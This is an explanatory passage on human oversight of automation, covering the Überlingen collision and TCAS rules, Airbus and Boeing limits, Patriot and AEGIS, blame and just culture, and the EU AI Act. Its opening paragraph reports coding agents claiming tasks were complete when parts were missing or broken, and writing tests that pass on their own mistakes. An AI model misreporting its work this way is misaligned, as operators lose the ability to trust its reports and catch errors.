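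The evidence an agent gives for its work can contain the same mistake as the work. If an agent misunderstands a request to give customers a 10% discount and takes off 10 dollars instead, it may write a test that expects the same wrong price, and the test will pass. The operator could catch this before accepting the work by checking whether a 200-dollar order comes to 180 dollars. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 41% of developers often encountered agents that reported a task as complete when parts were missing or broken.

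## Rules, responsibility and blame

An operator with only seconds to act cannot inspect evidence, so an organisation can decide in advance which instruction operators must follow. Aviation has such a rule for its last defence against mid-air collisions, but the rule was not clear until after two aircraft had collided.

### The collision over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154 with 69 people on board and a Boeing 757 freighter with two pilots were flying at 36,000 feet over southern Germany, on paths that crossed at a right angle. A controller in Zurich was responsible for both. Each aircraft had TCAS, a system that detects nearby aircraft and instructs the pilots to climb or descend if there is a risk of collision. The two units coordinate these instructions, known as resolution advisories, so that one aircraft climbs and the other descends.

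BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigators, reconstructs the collision between a Tupolev and a Boeing. Forty-three seconds before the collision, the controller told the Tupolev crew to descend. Seven seconds later, as they began descending, TCAS instructed them to climb and the Boeing crew to descend. The Boeing crew followed TCAS, but the Tupolev crew kept descending as the controller had told them to. A Tupolev copilot with no official duties on that flight pointed out twice that TCAS was calling for a climb, but the captain replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller then repeated his instruction. The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, and all 71 people died.

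The controller did not know what TCAS had instructed, because the system did not send its advisories to the ground. The Boeing crew reported their descent 13 seconds before the collision, but he did not hear them. He thought he had solved the problem and had turned to a third aircraft on another frequency.

He was also working alone, at two workstations, while his colleague rested. Maintenance had disabled a visual alert that would have warned him about two and a half minutes before the collision. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger two minutes beforehand but could not reach him by telephone. BFU found that the immediate causes were the controller's late instruction and the Tupolev crew's descent against the advisory. It also blamed the Swiss air navigation company, whose managers had for years tolerated controllers working alone at night, and the contradictory international rules on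 TCAS.

The Tupolev's operating manual had the same contradiction. It prohibited manoeuvres against a TCAS advisory, but it also described air traffic control as the basic system for avoiding collisions and TCAS as an aid when the crew had no contact with the controller. BFU believes that the crew would have followed TCAS if the controller had not spoken first.

The outcome depended on the combination of the two crews' choices:

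| | Boeing follows TCAS and descends | Boeing stays level |
|---|---|---|
| Tupolev follows TCAS and climbs | Aircraft move apart | Aircraft move apart |
| Tupolev follows the controller and descends | Collision | About 1,100 feet apart |

The 1,100-foot figure depends on the Tupolev descending exactly as it did. The controller had not told the Boeing to change height, so his plan might have worked if both crews had ignored TCAS, but it failed because only one did. Even a crew that correctly judged the controller more reliable than TCAS could have caused a collision by following him, because it could not know what the other crew would do. When crews follow a common rule, each knows what to expect from the other.

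### What the rule requires and how often pilots comply

Three months after the accident, BFU recommended that the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) require pilots to follow an advisory whatever the controller says before, during or after it. According to *Resolution advisories* (2025), by the Swiss aviation regulator BAZL, pilots must now respond immediately even if the advisory contradicts the controller. The exception, according to the flight operations website OPSGROUP, is a more serious danger, such as hitting the ground or stalling.

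In the United States, pilots may also decline an advisory if they have definitely seen the other aircraft and can keep safely clear of it. This exception needs care. At Überlingen, the Tupolev's crew saw the Boeing from about 10 nautical miles away, and the navigator said it would pass beneath them. The BFU concluded that neither crew could have avoided the collision by sight, because it was dark and the aircraft were closing at more than 700 knots.

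Compliance is still far from complete. Michalski and Drozdowski (2022), in *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection*, examined 1,176 advisories in 12 months of European radar data, collected in 2020 or earlier. By a strict method, pilots were following 38% of them correctly after eight seconds. By a second method, which allowed for reaction time and limits on acceleration, pilots followed 55% correctly and another 31% too slowly or too gently.

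The methods differ most on how often pilots did the opposite of what TCAS instructed. OPSGROUP reported that 34% of aircraft had manoeuvred in the wrong direction, but the figure is about 1% under the more lenient method. Suppose an aircraft is climbing at 2,100 feet per minute when TCAS instructs the pilot to level off. In the standard model, the pilot takes five seconds to react, after which the climb rate falls by about 480 feet per minute every second. After eight seconds the aircraft is still climbing at about 650 feet per minute, so the strict method can count a textbook response as an opposite one, and Michalski and Drozdowski suspect that it does.

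Even so, by either method, pilots fully complied with only about a third of the advisories to climb or descend. The radar data cannot show why. In a survey of 3,800 pilots by EUROCONTROL and the airline association IATA, pilots had not followed 15% of advisories. The main reason was that they had seen the other aircraft.

The rule therefore specifies what pilots should do but does not ensure they do it promptly. Airbus' *Safe Handling of TCAS Alerts* recommends functions that link TCAS to the autopilot and the pilot's guidance display. These functions make it easier to comply but also give the automation more of the work.

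### What a fixed rule costs

A rule that operators must always follow the automation prevents them from overriding it even when they would be right to. Suppose that TCAS gives a harmful instruction in 2 of 10,000 conflicts. Pilots using their own judgement might refuse one of those two, but also refuse 100 of the 9,998 good instructions. Under the rule, pilots would follow one more harmful instruction and 100 more good ones. The rule is better unless wrongly following an instruction does more than 100 times as much harm as wrongly refusing one.

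These numbers are invented, and they would be different if pilots had better information. Exceptions can recover some of the loss if they depend on something the operator can recognise quickly, such as a ground-proximity warning. An exception for when the pilot is confident would bring back the original problem, because the Tupolev's captain had no doubt that the controller was right.

A fixed rule also suits work less well when the automation is often wrong or people have time to check it. TCAS handles one narrow kind of danger, and an advisory gives the crew well under a minute to act. BFU argued that a crew in that situation has no better basis for a decision than the advisory. That argument would not apply to a doctor who has an hour to consider a diagnosis.

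### Limits on the pilot and limits on the automation

Designers can build the choice into the machine instead of writing it in a manual. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares the two main makers of large airliners. Airbus sets hard limits, so the flight controls will not carry out a command that would damage the aircraft or cause a loss of control. Boeing uses soft limits, which warn pilots but let them override the limit.

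A hard limit protects against a pilot's mistake, but it could also block an unusual manoeuvre that the pilot has good reason to attempt. A soft limit allows both the manoeuvre and the mistake. Kahn and colleagues consider both approaches successful when manufacturers apply them consistently, and both companies' aircraft have good safety records.

Under Boeing's design philosophy, pilots formally have final authority over the automation, but the 737 MAX pilots did not know enough to use that authority reliably. Boeing had added software called MCAS to the plane to help prevent stalls. Pilots could override it, but Boeing had not explained it to them well. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. The NTSB found that the pilots' responses did not match what Boeing had assumed when it assessed the software's risks.

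In 2009, ice on an Air France Airbus over the Atlantic caused inconsistent speed readings, and the autopilot switched off. The crew then stalled the aircraft, which the automation normally prevents, and a flurry of alerts made it hard for them to recognise what was happening. Some analysts argued that Airbus's protections had made pilots too dependent on automation.

These accidents do not show which philosophy is safer, because they were rare, each had several causes, and Boeing departed from its own principles in the 737 MAX.

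### Patriot and AEGIS

Kahn and colleagues also compare two American air-defence systems with similar automation, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's AEGIS. Both track aircraft and missiles and can fire at them. Each can leave identification and firing to people, or do them automatically unless someone intervenes.

The Army's 2002 guidance made automatic mode the default for Patriot, partly because a ballistic missile leaves operators very little time. In the 2003 Iraq war, Patriot was involved in three friendly-fire incidents. In two of them, the system misidentified coalition aircraft, and three people died. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, blamed a chain of human and machine failures, including operating procedures, displays and software that did not suit the mission.

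In some of the incidents, Patriot was in semi-automatic mode, which required an operator to confirm the engagement, and the operator did so. John Hawley, who studied Patriot for the Army, argued that a semi-automatic system with poorly trained operators is in effect fully automatic. Critics said the training had consisted of rote drills rather than practice in judgement. Requiring a person's approval therefore added little protection, as also happened with the testers who approved most of a coding agent's dangerous commands.

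The Navy put more weight on human decisions. Several sailors help identify each aircraft, even when AEGIS could do so automatically. But in 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, AEGIS had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and climbing, but the crew reported it as military and descending. The crew was fighting Iranian ships at the time and had received warnings of an attack. Later researchers also pointed to the design of the AEGIS display and the crew's expectations.

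The comparison can't establish that the Army trusted its system too much and the Navy too little. The incidents were 15 years apart, in different wars, and nobody has counted how often each policy prevented a mistake. The Navy didn't leave everything to judgement either. A 1991 training manual set a rule in advance: if time was short and an aircraft did not return the correct identification signal, sailors had to assume it was an enemy. This rule is dangerous when the identification equipment fails, which the manual warned could happen.

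### Blame for following and blame for overriding

Daeunert's operator can expect to be questioned closely after a bad outcome, whether they followed the system or overrode it. If one choice brings more blame than the other when it turns out to be wrong, operators have a reason to choose what is safer for themselves.

Suppose an operator disagrees with the automation, which is only 40% likely to be right. If either error does 100 units of harm, the expected loss is 60 for following and 40 for overriding, so the operator should override. But suppose the employer's punishment would do the operator 200 units of harm for wrongly overriding and only 50 for wrongly following. The operator's own expected loss is then 30 for following and 80 for overriding. They might follow a decision they do not trust, and training to reduce over-trust would not change their choice.

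Experiments on legal blame suggest that this imbalance can be real in medicine. In 2021, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer asked 2,000 American adults to judge doctors whose patients had been harmed. When an AI recommended standard care, people judged doctors more favourably for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When the AI recommended unusual care, people did not judge doctors more favourably for rejecting it.

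In a 2025 experiment by Bernstein and colleagues, mock jurors were more likely to find against a radiologist who had missed an abnormality if an AI had detected it than if the AI had missed it too. The AI's success is also evidence that the abnormality was visible, so the jurors may not have been penalizing the override itself. Either way, a radiologist who fears a lawsuit has a reason to defer to the AI. Neither experiment shows how employers judge pilots or plant operators.

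### The moral crumple zone and just culture

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which people blame the nearest human for a failure they had little power to prevent. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the operator absorbs the blame, protecting the reputation of the technology and the organisation behind it.

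The UK Post Office scandal, which Kahn and colleagues describe as a case of automation bias, followed a similar pattern. A faulty accounting system led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 people who ran local post offices. Those responsible accepted the system's figures even though this meant believing that hundreds of postmasters were thieves. The postmasters, who were not supervising the software, bore the consequences of its errors because others trusted it more than they trusted the postmasters.

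Elish's idea is a warning about where blame tends to fall, but doesn't settle who is responsible in a particular case. Operators sometimes have the time and evidence to prevent an accident, as the second officer of the Royal Majesty did. Investigators also don't always limit blame to the person closest to the accident. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that the Swiss air navigation company received the most criticism for the collision and accepted the findings about its training and safety management. The US road safety regulator examined nearly a thousand crashes involving Tesla's driver-assistance system and found both that drivers had misused it and that its design did not keep them sufficiently engaged.

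Aviation's main answer to unfair blame is "just culture". As European Union law defines it, organisations do not punish front-line staff for actions or decisions that fit their experience and training, but they do not tolerate gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts. Organisations judge a decision by what the operator could reasonably have known, so they do not punish an operator for a bad outcome alone.

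Just culture also helps the organisation learn how reliable its automation is. Daeunert, who sits on EUROCONTROL's Just Culture Committee, describes operators who find a workaround for an error and never report it. Others report an error many times, get no response and give up, and the developers then assume the error has gone. He advises managers to answer every report, even if the answer is no or the repair will take time. Without operators' reports, designers have less evidence of when operators should override.

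Someone must still decide what counts as gross negligence, and hindsight can influence that decision too. A just culture inside a company doesn't necessarily protect its staff from prosecutors or lawsuits. It also works poorly when rules contradict each other. The Tupolev's crew broke one part of their manual by following another, so a judgement about whether they had followed their training would depend on which part was used to assess them.

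### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to this work must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
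- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop it safely

When a system identifies someone remotely by their face or other physical features, at least two qualified people must generally confirm the match before anyone acts on it. The Act does not cover military systems such as Patriot, and aviation has its own safety legislation.

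These duties were due to apply from August 2026. The 2026 amendments postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists as high-risk, including hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

A common objection is that a right to override is useless to someone who lacks the time, knowledge or authority to exercise it. In the cases above, the Tupolev's crew had about half a minute to resolve a contradiction, the 737 MAX pilots did not know enough about MCAS, and an employee who expects punishment for a wrong override has only formal authority. A law that accepted this kind of oversight would create a moral crumple zone, because a company could give a clerk an override button and 200 decisions an hour, then blame the clerk for the ones that went wrong.

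The Act partly addresses this. Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. But it does not set a minimum time per decision or specify how an employer should treat an override that turns out badly. Awareness of automation bias is also a weak safeguard by itself, since students in Skitka's and Manzey's studies followed wrong advice after being warned about it.

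### Trust among UK air traffic controllers

Air traffic control shows what effective authority to override automation can look like in daily work. For *Trustworthy AI* (Procter and Rouncefield, 2025), researchers observed controllers in two UK operations rooms and interviewed 12 of them. The controllers used tools that predict conflicts between aircraft, and had learned when to doubt them. One said that at least half of the conflicts a tool predicted for climbing aircraft were not real. Another considered a tool right about 90% of the time and knew the situations in which it had misled them before.

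Procter and Rouncefield call these patterns "trust contours", because trust in a tool is higher in some situations than in others. In Lee and See's terms, the controllers' trust has specificity. The researchers conclude that a tool does not have to be perfect to be useful, as long as controllers can recognise where it is weak.

Controllers learn these weaknesses together, in regular teams called watches, whose members share tips and observe how others use the tools. *Trust & Air Traffic Control* (Procter and Rouncefield, 2026) describes how trust in colleagues and in the institution supports this work. Controllers use shortcuts and leave more unsaid with an experienced colleague whose style they know. They are more explicit and cautious with a newcomer, but can still assume basic competence because the institution has trained and tested everyone in the room.

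The institution also trains controllers never to rely solely on a tool when making a decision, and they compare one tool with another when they are unsure. A controller who ignores a false warning is therefore doing the job as taught. This is the opposite of the TCAS rule, but both can be sensible because controllers usually have more time and information than a crew seconds from a collision.

The studies rely on observation and controllers' self-reports. They do not measure how often controllers wrongly dismissed a real conflict, so they cannot show that their trust was well calibrated. Controllers on a watch could also pass on bad habits as easily as good ones.

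Project Bluebird, which also produced the study of controllers watching two software agents, may change this arrangement. An agent might recommend actions for the controller to accept or reject, or it might control the traffic while a person steps in when its proposed action seems wrong. UK controllers must currently handle traffic for at least 14 hours a month to stay qualified, and someone who only supervised an agent might not get that practice. Procter and Rouncefield suggest rotating roles and keeping regular hands-on work. Controllers would also have to learn the agent's weaknesses from experience, and each software update could change those weaknesses.
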